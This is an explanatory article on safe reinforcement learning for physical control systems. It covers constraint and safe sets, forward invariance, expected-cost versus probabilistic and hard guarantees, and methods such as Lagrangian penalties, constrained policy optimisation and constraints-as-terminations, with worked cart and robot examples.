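# Constraint satisfaction and terminal safe sets in reinforcement learning for control

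## What does it mean for a learned controller to satisfy its constraints?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Engineers use it to train controllers for drones, legged robots and vehicles, all of which must operate within limits. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) lists typical ones: a robot arm must not exceed the torque its motors can bear, a car must keep a minimum distance from other traffic, and a drone must stay between a minimum and a maximum altitude. A standard learning algorithm maximises reward and does not guarantee that the controller will respect any of these limits. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tabulates the guarantees that come with each family of methods, and its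 entry for model-free reinforcement learning, which learns without a model of the system, is "none intrinsic".

Safe reinforcement learning tries to supply the missing assurance, and it borrows most of its concepts from control theory. Its central phrase, "satisfies its constraints", can mean several things. A system may be within every limit now but certain to break one of them half a second later. It may stay within its limits on average, with high probability, or always, and it may do so only after learning has finished.

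### States, inputs, policies and rewards

The state s of a system is the set of quantities that determine how it will move next. For a drone, these are its position, velocity, orientation and rotation rates. The input u, called the action in reinforcement learning, is what the controller chooses, such as the thrust of each rotor. The dynamics are the rule s′ = f(s, u, w) that gives the next state s′, where w stands for disturbances such as wind. A policy, or feedback controller, maps each state to an input or to a probability distribution over inputs.

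The usual mathematical frame for learning a policy is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the transition probabilities from each state and action to the next state, a reward r for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected return, the sum of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. Control engineers usually minimise a cost where learning researchers maximise a reward, but the two differ only by a sign (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021, *Safe Learning in Robotics*).

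Constraints come in two kinds. Input constraints restrict what the controller may command, and they are easy to enforce because a line of code can clip any command to the permitted range before it reaches the motor. State constraints restrict which states the system may enter. They are much harder to enforce because the controller sets only a force, which affects the state after a delay that depends on the dynamics.

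### The constraint set and the safe set

A cart on a straight track shows the difficulty. The cart has a mass of 1 kg, a position x and a velocity v. Its position must satisfy |x| ≤ 1 m, with a wall at either end. Its motor controls the acceleration u, which must satisfy |u| ≤ 1 m/s².

The constraint set contains the states that currently satisfy every stated limit, and its complement is the failure set. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) describes both sets with a constraint function c(s) that is zero or positive when the limits hold and negative when they don't. For the cart, c = 1 − |x|. This function doesn't depend on velocity, so the constraint set includes states in which the cart is one centimetre from the wall and moving towards it at any speed.

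Now suppose the cart is at x = 0.5 m, moving right at v = 1.2 m/s. It is within its limits, but stopping from speed v at full braking takes a distance of v²/2, here 0.72 m, and only 0.5 m remains. Even if the controller brakes fully from this instant, the cart hits the wall 0.54 seconds later at 0.66 m/s. At 1.2 m/s, it had to start full braking by x = 0.28 m to stop in time.

The exact boundary between recoverable and doomed states follows from a short calculation. While the cart moves right, let q = x + v²/2, the point at which it would come to rest under full braking. Its rate of change is v + vu = v(1 + u). Since u is never below −1, q cannot fall as long as the cart is moving right. There are then two cases:

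- If q ≤ 1, full braking holds q constant and the cart stops at x = q, within the limit.
- If q starts at some q₀ > 1, then v²/2 = q − x is at least q₀ − 1 for as long as x ≤ 1. The speed therefore cannot drop below √(2(q₀ − 1)), and the cart reaches the wall in finite time whatever the controller does.

So a cart moving right can stay within its limits forever if and only if x ≥ −1 and x + v²/2 ≤ 1. By symmetry, the conditions for a cart moving left are x ≤ 1 and −x + v²/2 ≤ 1. The states that meet these conditions form the cart's maximal safe set. In this set, the cart can move towards the right-hand wall at up to 1 m/s at x = 0.5 m, 1.41 m/s at the centre and 2 m/s at the far left end. All states with |x| ≤ 1 m and |v| ≤ 2 m/s are within the limits, but the maximal safe set covers only two thirds of that region.

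Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, derive the same parabola for a single wall and call the states beyond it inevitable collision states. Their article opens with an F-16 flight in May 2016. The student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. It had not hit anything, so in the narrow sense it still satisfied its constraints, but it was running out of height to pull out of the dive. An automatic system monitoring this margin took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

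### Invariance

The general version of the cart's boundary uses control-invariant sets. A set of states is control-invariant if, from every state in it, some admissible input always keeps the system in the set. A safe set is a control-invariant set that lies inside the constraint set. The constraint set itself is usually not control-invariant. *Backup Control Barrier Functions (2021)* explains that when a system like the cart is at its position limit with a positive velocity, no bounded input can stop it from crossing the limit.

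A system can have many safe sets. For the cart, the states at rest with |x| ≤ 1 form one, since u = 0 leaves the cart where it is. Small sets like this are useful as terminal safe sets, in which a finite plan must end. The union of any collection of safe sets is also safe, because at each state the controller can use an input that keeps the system in whichever member set contains that state. The union of all safe sets is therefore the largest one, called the maximal safe set or viability kernel.

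No policy can guarantee lasting safety from a state outside the maximal safe set. Suppose a policy guarantees lasting safety from a state s₀, and consider the set of all states the system might visit from s₀ under that policy, for any disturbance that may occur. Every state in this set satisfies the constraints, and from each one the policy supplies an input that keeps the system in the set. The set is therefore control-invariant and lies inside the constraint set, which makes it a safe set. The maximal safe set must contain it, and so must contain s₀.

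The undisturbed cart is certain to collide once it is outside the set. When there are disturbances, the proof shows only that no policy can guarantee safety against every disturbance the model allows, so a favorable gust may still save a drone that is outside the set.

From any state in the maximal safe set, there is some way to stay safe, but a particular policy may not take it. Whether it does depends on forward invariance. A set is forward-invariant under a policy if the system, once in the set, never leaves it under that policy. For example, a cautious controller that always brakes at half strength, 0.5 m/s², has a stopping distance of v², so it keeps the cart safe only within the boundary x + v² = 1. At x = 0.5 m, the highest safe speed is then 0.71 m/s, down from 1 m/s in the maximal safe set. A policy that always pushes right has no safe states. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that safety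 is defined only for a system together with its controller.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses the maximal safe set to define which policies are acceptable. In each state of the set, a policy may take only actions that are certain to keep the system in the set at the next step. The paper proves that the policies restricted to these actions form the largest class that is safe for all time from every starting state in the set. In the cart example, the motor may do anything for a short while when the state is well inside the boundary, but it must brake fully when the state is on the boundary and the cart is moving towards the wall. Safety filters apply a test of this kind to the proposed action at every step and change the action where necessary.

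*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) shows by induction why a one-step test is enough. If the system starts in a verified state, and every verified action leads only to states that also have a verified action, then the controller always has a safe action available. The proof requires a verified starting state because some states cannot be made safe. For example, no algorithm can keep a cart released at x = 0.5 m and v = 1.2 m/s within its constraints.

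### Three strengths of guarantee

Lasting safety without exception is a demanding standard, and much of the literature works with something weaker. Suppose that a learned policy drives the cart for many episodes of 1,000 steps each, and charge a cost of 1 for every step on which |x| exceeds 1 m. (For this purpose the walls are lines on the floor, so that the cart can overrun them and come back.)

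The weakest of the three common guarantees keeps the expected total cost of an episode within a budget d:

E[Σ γᵏ c(sₖ, uₖ)] ≤ d,

where c is now the cost of a step. Decision problems with such a budget are known as constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs), and most work in safe reinforcement learning starts from them. The next guarantee bounds the probability that an episode contains any violation. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

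P(every state of the episode lies in the permitted set) ≥ 1 − δ.

The strongest guarantee allows no violation at any time. Oh and colleagues require the probability of ever entering the failure set to be zero. With γ = 1 for simplicity, three hypothetical policies for the cart show how much these standards differ.

| Behaviour of the policy | Expected cost at most 1 | At least 99% of episodes clean | No violation at any time |
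|---|---|---|---|
| Overruns the limit for one step in every episode | met | broken | broken |
| Overruns it in 1 episode out of 100, for 100 steps | met | met | broken |
| Never overruns it | met | met | met |

The first two policies have the same expected cost, yet one breaks the limit in every episode and the other in one out of a hundred, so expected cost does not determine the probability of failure. A sufficiently tight budget does bound that probability. Every episode with a violation has a cost of at least 1, so an expected cost below 0.01 means that fewer than 1% of episodes contain one. But such a budget would also reject the second policy, which meets the 1% target but has an expected cost a hundred times too high. Mestres and colleagues likewise conclude that the two formulations are not equivalent, although one can be made to imply the other. Discounting makes them differ more,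 because with γ = 0.99 a violation at step 500 adds less than 0.007 to the total, and a policy can fail late in the episode with almost no effect on its discounted cost.

The probability in a probabilistic guarantee may refer to a single step or to a whole episode. Brunke and colleagues' middle level of safety requires each constraint to hold with at least a stated probability at each step. If that probability is 99% and violations at different steps are independent, the chance of completing 100 steps without a violation is about 37%. Mestres and colleagues' formula covers the whole episode, which is more useful for deciding whether to launch a drone. Even with a per-episode guarantee, the risk accumulates over a system's working life. For comparison, Hobbs and colleagues cite the standard in commercial aviation, where "extremely improbable" failures have a probability of 10⁻⁹, or about one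 in a billion flight hours.

Oh and colleagues object to expected-cost budgets because they permit rare catastrophes on individual runs. The objection is sound for collisions, but it doesn't rule out these budgets for every constraint. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions (2025)* reserves hard constraints for cases in which a single violation is catastrophic, such as collisions, aircraft attitude limits and voltage limits in power systems. It recommends soft constraints for preferences, for exploration in simulation, and for breaches from which the system can recover, such as a slight overshoot in speed. One controller often needs both. Brunke and colleagues note that input limits are typically hard, while state limits may be soft.

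A guarantee without exceptions is not always possible, because it requires disturbances with a known bound. If the model adds Gaussian noise to the cart's position, the noise is unbounded, so from every state the cart has some chance of ending up beyond the wall at the next step, and the maximal safe set is empty. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend probabilistic methods for systems whose measurement errors, modelling errors and disturbances cannot be bounded.

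### Safety in training and safety in deployment

Each of these guarantees may hold for only the last of the policies π₁, π₂, …, πₙ that learning produces (safety after convergence) or for all of them (safety during training). Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) build their survey, *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, around this distinction. Many algorithms for CMDPs offer only safety after convergence, according to Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

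A controller that is safe after training may still have violated its constraints while learning. In an experiment in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (2021), an agent learned its own safety constraint from experience over twenty episodes, starting from a cautious first estimate. Its final policy was safe from nearly every state of the viability kernel, but the agent had entered the failure set four times during learning, the last time in episode 15. These failures do no damage in a simulator, but with a real drone they would be four crashes, however good the final policy. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) say in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that poor performance during learning is tolerable, but a breach of safety is not.

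The phrase "safety throughout learning" doesn't specify how strong the guarantee is. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their method satisfies its constraint in every episode. However, the constraint is a budget on expected cost, so individual violations can still occur within that budget.

Mestres and colleagues extend the training-time guarantee to the probability of failure. They bound the constraint violation across a series of policy updates by the bias of the estimates plus an error that shrinks as the number of episodes per update grows. Suppose the target failure probability is 1%, and the learner must estimate it to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence over 1,000 updates. Then one term of their formula alone requires about 220,000 episodes per update, and a second term, which grows with the number of policy parameters, requires more. A policy that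 exactly meets the 1% target would fail in about 2,200 of those episodes. That is acceptable in simulation, and Mestres and colleagues did transfer their policies from simulation to a humanoid robot and a small drone without further training. They acknowledge that their practical implementation does not meet all the assumptions of the theory.

Safety in training does not guarantee safety in deployment either. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees (2026)* attributes failures to differences between the states an agent meets in training and those it meets afterwards, and adds that visiting every state in training can be infeasible. A training record without violations is evidence only about the states the agent visited. Forward invariance is a stronger basis for expecting safety because it covers every state in the set, visited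 or not. It holds in deployment provided the system starts inside the set, the dynamics still match the model, and whatever kept the policy in the set during training is still in place.

### What must be known before exploration

A learner that has to be safe from its first action needs some prior knowledge of the system. Suppose the cart's designer knows only that the brakes slow it at some positive rate b. The stopping distance from speed v is v²/(2b), which exceeds any length of track if b is small enough. The designer therefore cannot certify any moving state as safe, including the one that follows the first push of the motor. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator (2024)* makes the same point for a linear system with two unknown parameters, where, without prior information, no first action is safe for all the values the parameters might take.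 Vignola and colleagues call the problem "generally ill-posed" without prior knowledge.

If the designer knows that the cart's unknown braking deceleration is at least 0.8 m/s², every state with x + v²/1.6 ≤ 1 is safe for a cart moving right, and at x = 0.5 m the learner may approach the wall at up to 0.89 m/s. Braking tests inside this region may then show that the true deceleration is close to 1 m/s², which expands the certified region towards the maximal safe set. Safe exploration generally starts in a small region certified from prior knowledge and expands it as data show that more states are safe.

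The methods require different forms of this knowledge. Krasowski and colleagues want guarantees without exception, so they require a verified safe starting state and a conformant model, whose predictions include everything the real system might do. The model can be much simpler than the real system as long as it leaves out nothing relevant. Vignola and colleagues assume a prior model with a known error bound and at least one policy that stays within the cost budget, with some margin, under all dynamics the bound allows. Wendl and colleagues also start from a safe but possibly mediocre policy, which may come from a simulator or recorded data.

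Many methods also assume a known Lipschitz constant, a cap on how fast a function can change, which lets the learner generalise from what it has measured. If a constraint value is 0.3 for one setting of the controller, and the value changes by at most 2 per unit of the setting, then every setting within 0.15 is also safe. *A computationally lightweight safe learning algorithm (2023)* combines this assumption with a known set of safe initial settings. For a robot arm that has to reach a target without hitting an obstacle, these can be settings that barely move the arm.

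The starting point also limits which policies the learner can find. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning (2025)* notes that exploration can expand the set of policies known to be safe but cannot discover safe policies disconnected from that set. A drone that has learned to pass a tree on the left and changes its route only in small steps would have to try flying into the trunk before it could learn to pass on the right. Without prior knowledge that covers the right side, it will keep to the left even if the other route is shorter.

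## How can constraints be written into the training objective?

Standard reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a sum of rewards, so the most direct way to impose a limit is to change what goes into that sum. The changes range from subtracting a penalty for each violation to reformulating the whole problem. All of these methods shape the policy during training, but they don't check its actions once it is in use.

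### Fixed penalties

The simplest encoding replaces the reward r with

r − λc,

where c is the cost of a step (1 if the step breaks a limit, 0 otherwise) and λ is a weight that the designer picks before training. Any learning algorithm can then run unchanged.

Choosing λ is difficult. Suppose the cart earns reward for shuttling quickly between the ends of its track, and the walls are again lines on the floor. A bold policy overruns the lines for 10 steps in each episode and earns 5 more reward than a cautious policy that never overruns them. The cautious policy scores higher only if 10λ exceeds 5, so with λ = 0.4 even a perfect learner chooses the bold one. The designer rarely knows these figures in advance, and a very large λ can discourage the cart from approaching the lines at all. If λ = 100 and the half-trained cart overruns a line for one step in 10% of its approaches, the penalty averages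 10 per approach. Unless reaching the end of the track earns more than that, the learner scores best by staying in the middle. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, describe both outcomes as typical of badly tuned penalties.

Discounting weakens the penalty further. With γ = 0.99, a penalty 200 steps away counts for 13% of its size. For a controller that makes 50 decisions a second, 200 steps is four seconds. If a risky manoeuvre earns a reward immediately and causes a crash four seconds later, the penalty has to be about 7.5 times the reward to outweigh it.

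### Lagrange multipliers

A CMDP replaces the weight with a budget. Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy and J_c(π) for its expected total cost. The problem is to maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d. If the system has a modest number of states and known transition probabilities, a linear programme solves this exactly. A drone satisfies neither condition, so most learning methods work with the Lagrangian

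L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d).

For any given λ, maximising L over policies is the same as learning with the penalised reward r − λc. The difference is that the algorithm now adjusts λ as it goes:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c(π) − d)),

where η is a step size. The multiplier rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under. Kushwaha and colleagues interpret it as the price of violating the constraint.

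In the cart example, training can fail to find the best solution, which for a budget of d = 1 is to act boldly in one episode out of ten. No value of λ makes this mixture the only best choice, because the bold policy is better whenever λ is below 0.5 and the cautious one whenever it is above. Suppose that λ starts at 0 with η = 0.02, and that the learner finds the best policy for each λ before the next update. The first three policies are bold, and each raises λ by 0.18, to 0.54. The learner then chooses the cautious policy, and λ falls by 0.02 per update until it drops below 0.5 and the bold policy is best again. From then on, one policy in ten is bold. The average cost over training is exactly 1, as the budget requires, but each bold policy has a cost of ten times the budget.

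Real policies change gradually rather than jumping between two extremes, but the multiplier still lags behind them. Belouadah and colleagues call this the dual-lag effect, in which the policy is unsafe while λ is too small and needlessly conservative once λ has grown too large. They add a second term that acts in the same update as the violation. The effective multiplier becomes λ + αG/‖∇G‖², where G is the excess of cost over budget, ∇G is its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, and α is between 0 and 1. Dividing by ‖∇G‖² keeps the correction small where the cost changes steeply and a large one would overshoot, and makes it larger where the cost is flat. The extra term vanishes when the policy is within budget, so it doesn't change which policies solve the problem.

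### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam and colleagues introduced constrained policy optimisation (CPO) in 2017. It looks for an update that respects the budget directly, without waiting for a multiplier to catch up. CPO is a trust-region method, which means that it limits how far the policy may move in one update, because data from the old policy predict the behaviour of the new one only if the two are similar. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives a simplified version. For a change Δθ in the policy's parameters,

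maximise aᵀΔθ
subject to bᵀΔθ + J_c(π_old) − d ≤ 0 and ½ΔθᵀHΔθ ≤ δ.

Here a and b are the estimated gradients of return and cost, H measures how strongly a change in the parameters alters the policy's action probabilities, and δ sets the size of the trust region. CPO then tries the resulting step and shortens it if the estimated reward or cost is worse than the approximation predicted.

The theory behind CPO bounds the worst violation that an update can cause, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes, but the bound is not zero. For example, if a policy has one parameter θ, a cost of θ² and a budget of 1, then at θ = 0.8 the cost is 0.64 and its gradient is 1.6, so the linear constraint allows a step of 0.36/1.6 = 0.225. The true cost at θ = 1.025 is 1.05, which is over budget. The check on the step would detect this if it measured the cost accurately, but rare failures are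 hard to measure. If a policy crashes in 1% of episodes, a batch of 50 episodes has a 61% chance of containing no crashes, in which case the estimated cost is zero.

A policy far over budget may also need a larger change than the trust region allows, in which case no allowed step satisfies the constraint. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that this undermines the guarantee of steady improvement.

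Even an exact solution to the CMDP guarantees only that the expected cost stays within the budget. If a crash costs 1 and ends the episode, a budget of 0.01 permits one crash in a hundred episodes. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same budget can permit one in fourteen, because a crash at step 200 adds only 0.13 to the discounted cost.

### Ending the episode

Early termination takes a different route, and stops paying the agent once it breaks the rules. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, turn this common trick into a formal method. Let b be the cost so far in the episode and C the most it may reach. The new reward is

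r′ = r while b ≤ C, and r′ = r_e once b > C,

after which the system stays in an absorbing state, one it cannot leave. With C = 0, the episode ends at the first violation. Sun and colleagues prove, for deterministic systems, that if the terminal reward r_e is low enough, the best policy for this ordinary, unconstrained problem is also the best policy for the constrained one. (A careless choice can have the opposite effect, since an agent that earns negative rewards may gain by failing early.)

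Ending an episode at a failure also leaves less to explore, because the learner never continues past that point. In a deterministic maze of 100 cells, 40 of them lava, termination lowers Sun and colleagues' worst-case bound on the reward lost during learning by a factor of at least 100/61, or about 1.6.

Ending an episode at the first violation limits the states the agent visits. If an untrained policy has a 5% chance of a violation at each step, only 0.6% of its episodes last 100 steps, so the agent can learn little from the later part of the task. Sun and colleagues call this limited state visitation and counter it with a policy network that has a memory, which helps the agent to generalise from the few states it has visited. The problem gets worse with many simultaneous constraints. With 60 of them, each satisfied 95% of the time independently of the others, fewer than 5% of steps are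 free of violations.

### Terminating with a probability

Legged robots have about that many constraints. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, which stands for Constraints as Terminations, make the termination gradual. Let eᵢ be the amount by which the robot exceeds limit i (zero if it doesn't), and Eᵢ a running average of the largest excess in recent batches of data. The probability of termination at a step is

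δ = maxᵢ pᵢ · min(eᵢ/Eᵢ, 1),

where pᵢ is a ceiling that the designer sets for each constraint. The simulation itself carries on. The learner simply multiplies the reward at that step and all later rewards by 1 − δ.

Suppose a joint with a torque limit of 3 N·m applies 4 N·m, and the largest recent excess is 2 N·m. With a ceiling of 0.25, δ is 0.125, so future rewards are scaled to 87.5% of their original value. Ten such steps in a row reduce them to 26%. Lowering the torque to 3.5 N·m would halve δ, so the learner benefits from reducing the torque even while it remains above the limit. Plain early termination doesn't provide this incentive, because every violation has the same result regardless of its size.

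Constraints are hard if the ceiling on their termination probability is 1, and soft if it is lower. Chane-Sane and colleagues treated collisions of the knees or body and excessive foot forces as hard constraints. The others, including those on torque, joint speed and posture, were soft, with a ceiling that rose from 0.05 to 0.25 during training so that the robot could explore early on before having to comply more strictly. Even for a hard constraint, termination is certain only when the excess is as large as the recent maximum.

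They tested the method on Solo-12, a light four-legged robot, with more than 60 constraints. The underlying learning algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method that also keeps each policy update small. The results below are for flat ground in simulation, averaged over four training runs.

| Method | Total reward | Time above the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Early termination at any violation | 0 | no gait learned |
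| CaT with every constraint hard | 0 | no gait learned |
| N-P3O, a penalty method | 593 | 8% |
| CaT with hard and soft constraints | 683 | 0.5% |

The two failures likely occurred because an untrained robot always violates some constraint, so it never receives a useful reward. On the real robot, a policy trained with CaT crossed stairs, a slope and a platform in 79% of attempts, and again exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. When Chane-Sane and colleagues also made following a commanded speed a constraint, success rose to 91% and the time above the limit to 1.7%. Exceeding the limit 0.5% of the time, or about 0.3 seconds per minute, is a good result for a motor that can withstand brief overloads, but it would be far too much for a limit that protects people.

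The formula can work poorly when one limit covers phases of a task that need different speeds. In *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated two-armed spacecraft to approach a tumbling piece of debris, grip it and stop its rotation. The spacecraft has to move at about 0.1 m/s during the approach, but should drift at no more than 0.01 m/s while it presses on the debris. With a single limit of 0.01 m/s, the approach exceeds the limit by 0.09 m/s in every batch, and this excess sets Eᵢ. If the spacecraft then exceeds the limit by 0.01 m/s during capture, δ = 0.25 × 0.01/0.09 ≈ 0.03, which has almost no effect. They replaced the constraint with a loose limit of 0.08 m/s that always applies and a tight limit of 0.01 m/s that applies only during contact. The tight limit has its own Eᵢ and a ceiling of 0.5, so the same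 drift now gives δ ≈ 0.5.

The final policy succeeded in 99.5% of 1,000 simulated trials. The debris never collided with the body of the spacecraft, and the arms exceeded their force limit of 20 N in 0.27% of steps.

### The remaining budget as part of the state

An agent with a budget for the whole episode needs to know how much of it is left. The same position and speed call for different actions if the cart may still overrun the line for five steps or has already used up its allowance. State augmentation adds the remaining budget b to the inputs of the policy:

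b₀ = d, bₖ₊₁ = bₖ − cₖ, with bₖ ≥ 0 required at every step.

Yang and colleagues trace this approach to work by Sootla and colleagues in 2022. It turns a constraint on a sum into a constraint on each state that must hold in every episode, not just on average. This rules out the rare but very bad episodes that a budget on the average can allow.

The agent now has more to learn. Sun and colleagues also add the number of steps left to the state, so with a budget of 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps, each physical state can have up to 26,000 versions. The budget also treats all violations alike. If a crash counts as 1, a budget of 25 allows a crash in every episode.

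*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark with eight simulated environments and a cost limit of 25, includes PPO-Sauté, a version of PPO that uses state augmentation. PPO-Sauté met the limit in two environments and otherwise behaved much like unconstrained PPO.

### The epigraph form

Many control tasks ask for stability as well as safety. In a stabilise-avoid problem, the controller must bring the system to a goal region, keep it there, and never enter the failure set on the way. Let l(s) be a task cost that is zero in the goal region and positive elsewhere, and let h(s) be positive when a limit is broken, so that h = |x| − 1 for the cart. So and Fan (2023), in *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, look for the smallest number z such that

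min over π of max{ maxₖ h(sₖ), Σ l(sₖ) − z } ≤ 0.

In this formula the budget, z, applies only to the task cost, not to the violations. Suppose policy A has a total task cost of 2 but overshoots the limit by 0.1 m, while policy B has a cost of 3 and stays at least 0.2 m clear. With z = 2.5, the larger of the two terms is 0.1 for A and 0.5 for B. A has the lower value, but it is positive, so the budget is too small. With z = 3, the value is still 0.1 for A but 0 for B. B now has the lower value and meets the condition, so the answer is z = 3 and policy B. A would fail the condition at any task cost, because its overshoot keeps its value at 0.1 or higher.

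So and Fan contrast the epigraph form with a Lagrangian method that tolerates no violations. In that method, the multiplier λ never falls, and it keeps rising as long as any violation remains. The gradients grow with it, which destabilises learning. Dividing the objective by 1 + λ restores the scale, but at λ = 1,000 it also shrinks the task cost to about a thousandth of its former weight, and the agent stops learning the task. In the epigraph form, z is added rather than multiplied, so it does not change the scale of the gradients.

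The method trains one policy for a range of budgets by giving it the budget z as an extra input, which decreases by l(s) at each step. It then learns the smallest workable z for each starting state. So and Fan applied it to a simulated F-16 with 17 state variables that had to settle at low altitude inside a narrow corridor. Across their test problems, the method's controllers were at least as safe as those of existing methods and had up to ten times their stabilisation performance, because they could stabilise from more starting states.

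Safety still depends on how accurately a neural network estimates the value in the formula. If it underestimates the value by 0.15 in the example above, A's 0.1 appears as −0.05. The search then accepts z = 2 and a policy that breaks the limit.

### Which states does a constraint keep safe?

The constraint on the real system applies forever, but designers often impose it for only a few steps ahead in the training problem to make that problem solvable. Yang and colleagues' theory describes the effects of this substitution. A state is initially feasible if some policy satisfies the training constraint from there. It is endlessly feasible if every later state is also initially feasible, whichever permitted actions the controller picks.

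In the main example, a car approaches an obstacle and can brake at up to 10 m/s². The controller acts every 0.1 s, and its objective is to minimize braking. In the model, a car at 10 m/s covers 1.0 m in the next step whatever it does, 1.9 m in two steps under full braking, and 5.5 m in the ten steps it takes to stop. The number of steps the constraint covers therefore determines which states count as initially feasible.

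| The distance must stay at or above zero for | Smallest distance at which a solution exists, at 10 m/s |
|---|---|
| 1 step | 1.0 m |
| 2 steps | 1.9 m |
| 5 steps | 4.0 m |
| 10 steps | 5.5 m |
| all future steps | 5.5 m |

A car 2 m from an obstacle and moving at 10 m/s can satisfy a two-step constraint even though it is certain to crash. The short constraint also leads the controller into such states. Starting 20 m away, the car coasts at full speed, because coasting carries no penalty and the next two steps are clear. At 1 m the controller finds no solution, and the car hits the obstacle at 9 m/s, although it could easily have stopped if it had braked earlier. A one-step constraint doesn't restrict the action at all, because braking changes the speed first and the distance only a step later. As Yang and colleagues lengthened the horizon, the set of initially feasible states shrank, and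 the set of states from which the controller stayed safe grew. At ten steps, both nearly coincided with the maximal safe set.

A feasibility function achieves the same result in one step, because it condenses the whole future into a number that is zero or negative only if the system can stay safe. For the car, they use

F = v²/20 − d,

the stopping distance minus the distance available. The controller has to keep F ≤ 0 at the next step. (The formula assumes continuous time and gives 5 m at 10 m/s, so in a model with steps of 0.1 s it needs a margin of half a metre.) A poor choice of function costs performance instead of safety. With kv² − d and k = 0.5, the car would need 50 m at 10 m/s, ten times its stopping distance.

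For systems without such a formula, the function has to be learned, and the cost of a CMDP is one candidate. If c is 1 for each violation, the expected total cost of a deterministic system is zero exactly when the policy never breaks a limit. In theory, a CMDP with a budget of zero in every state would therefore recover the maximal safe set. Discounting makes this fragile because, at γ = 0.99, a violation 1,000 steps ahead adds only 0.00004 to the total, which a neural network can hardly distinguish from zero. Safety value functions, which record the smallest margin along a trajectory, make better use of continuous quantities such as distance. Yang and colleagues caution that approximation errors can invalidate the guarantee of any learned function of this kind.

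The theory also applies to policies that are still being trained. The car's policy was trained with a ten-step constraint. After 10 iterations, it kept the car safe only when starting in a small region, but after 10,000 it did so from nearly the whole maximal safe set.

### Violations and returns in comparative tests

*Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) compares penalty methods, Lagrangian methods, and trust-region methods such as CPO. The Lagrangian methods oscillated around the cost limit and converged less reliably to a safe policy. The paper's method, a refined penalty method called C3PO, achieved higher reward than earlier penalty methods and stayed closer to the limits, but it did not outperform the trust-region methods on every task.

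*SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark of operations research problems, also reports results that favour trust-region methods. CPO and two related algorithms gave the most stable combination of reward and violations. One of the two, TRPO-Lag, which combines a trust region with a Lagrange multiplier, was among the best. Lagrangian methods that reuse old data were less consistent. The size of the policy updates may therefore matter more than the multiplier itself.

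*SteinGate* (2026) reports worse results for the same algorithms. On Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot tasks, TRPO-Lag and its PPO counterpart ran persistently above the cost limit, CPO stayed close to it or above it, and state augmentation often exceeded it. The paper proposes a competing method, so its baselines may not have been tuned as carefully as possible. SafeOR-Gym does not promote a competing method, but its tasks are far from robotics. The rankings evidently depend on the task, and none of these tests supports relying on a budget method to stay within its limit throughout training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* likewise says that Lagrangian methods suit constraints on expected cost, but that physical systems often need further safeguards.

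### The case for soft encodings

The methods in this section remain popular because most of them need only a signal that reports violations, so the designer doesn't have to supply the equations of motion or compute a safe set. They also scale to larger problems. Classical grid-based safety computations are practical only up to about five state variables, according to So and Fan, whereas Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues' policy takes 93 numbers as input and trained in about 50 minutes on one desktop graphics card.

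Constraints can also make the designer's job easier. A conventional reward for a legged robot may have a dozen terms whose weights have no physical meaning, while a torque limit comes from the motor's data sheet. In *Constraints as Rewards*, Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025) replaced the reward entirely with constraints to train a six-legged robot with wheels to stand up. The constraints included a final pose within set tolerances, no contact between body and floor, and hip joints no faster than 2 rad/s. The Lagrange multipliers served as weights, which the algorithm adjusted automatically. The robot learned to stand up in simulation and did so in reality without further training. None of five hand-made reward functions produced the target pose, though the paper doesn't claim that no reward function could.

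Soft encodings work best when briefly exceeding a limit does no harm, and designers can often arrange for that by setting limits below what the hardware can deliver. On Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues' spacecraft, the joint torque limit was 5 N·m, although the weakest joints could deliver 13 N·m, and the thrust limit was half of what the thrusters could produce. Violations therefore used some of this reserve without causing damage.

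However, a policy learns to stay within its limits only in the situations it trained on. When the debris tumbled at up to 0.65 rad/s about each axis, compared with 0.25 in training, success fell from 99.5% to 80%. The spacecraft exceeded its tight rotation limit in 38% of steps, up from 3%, but still had no collisions.

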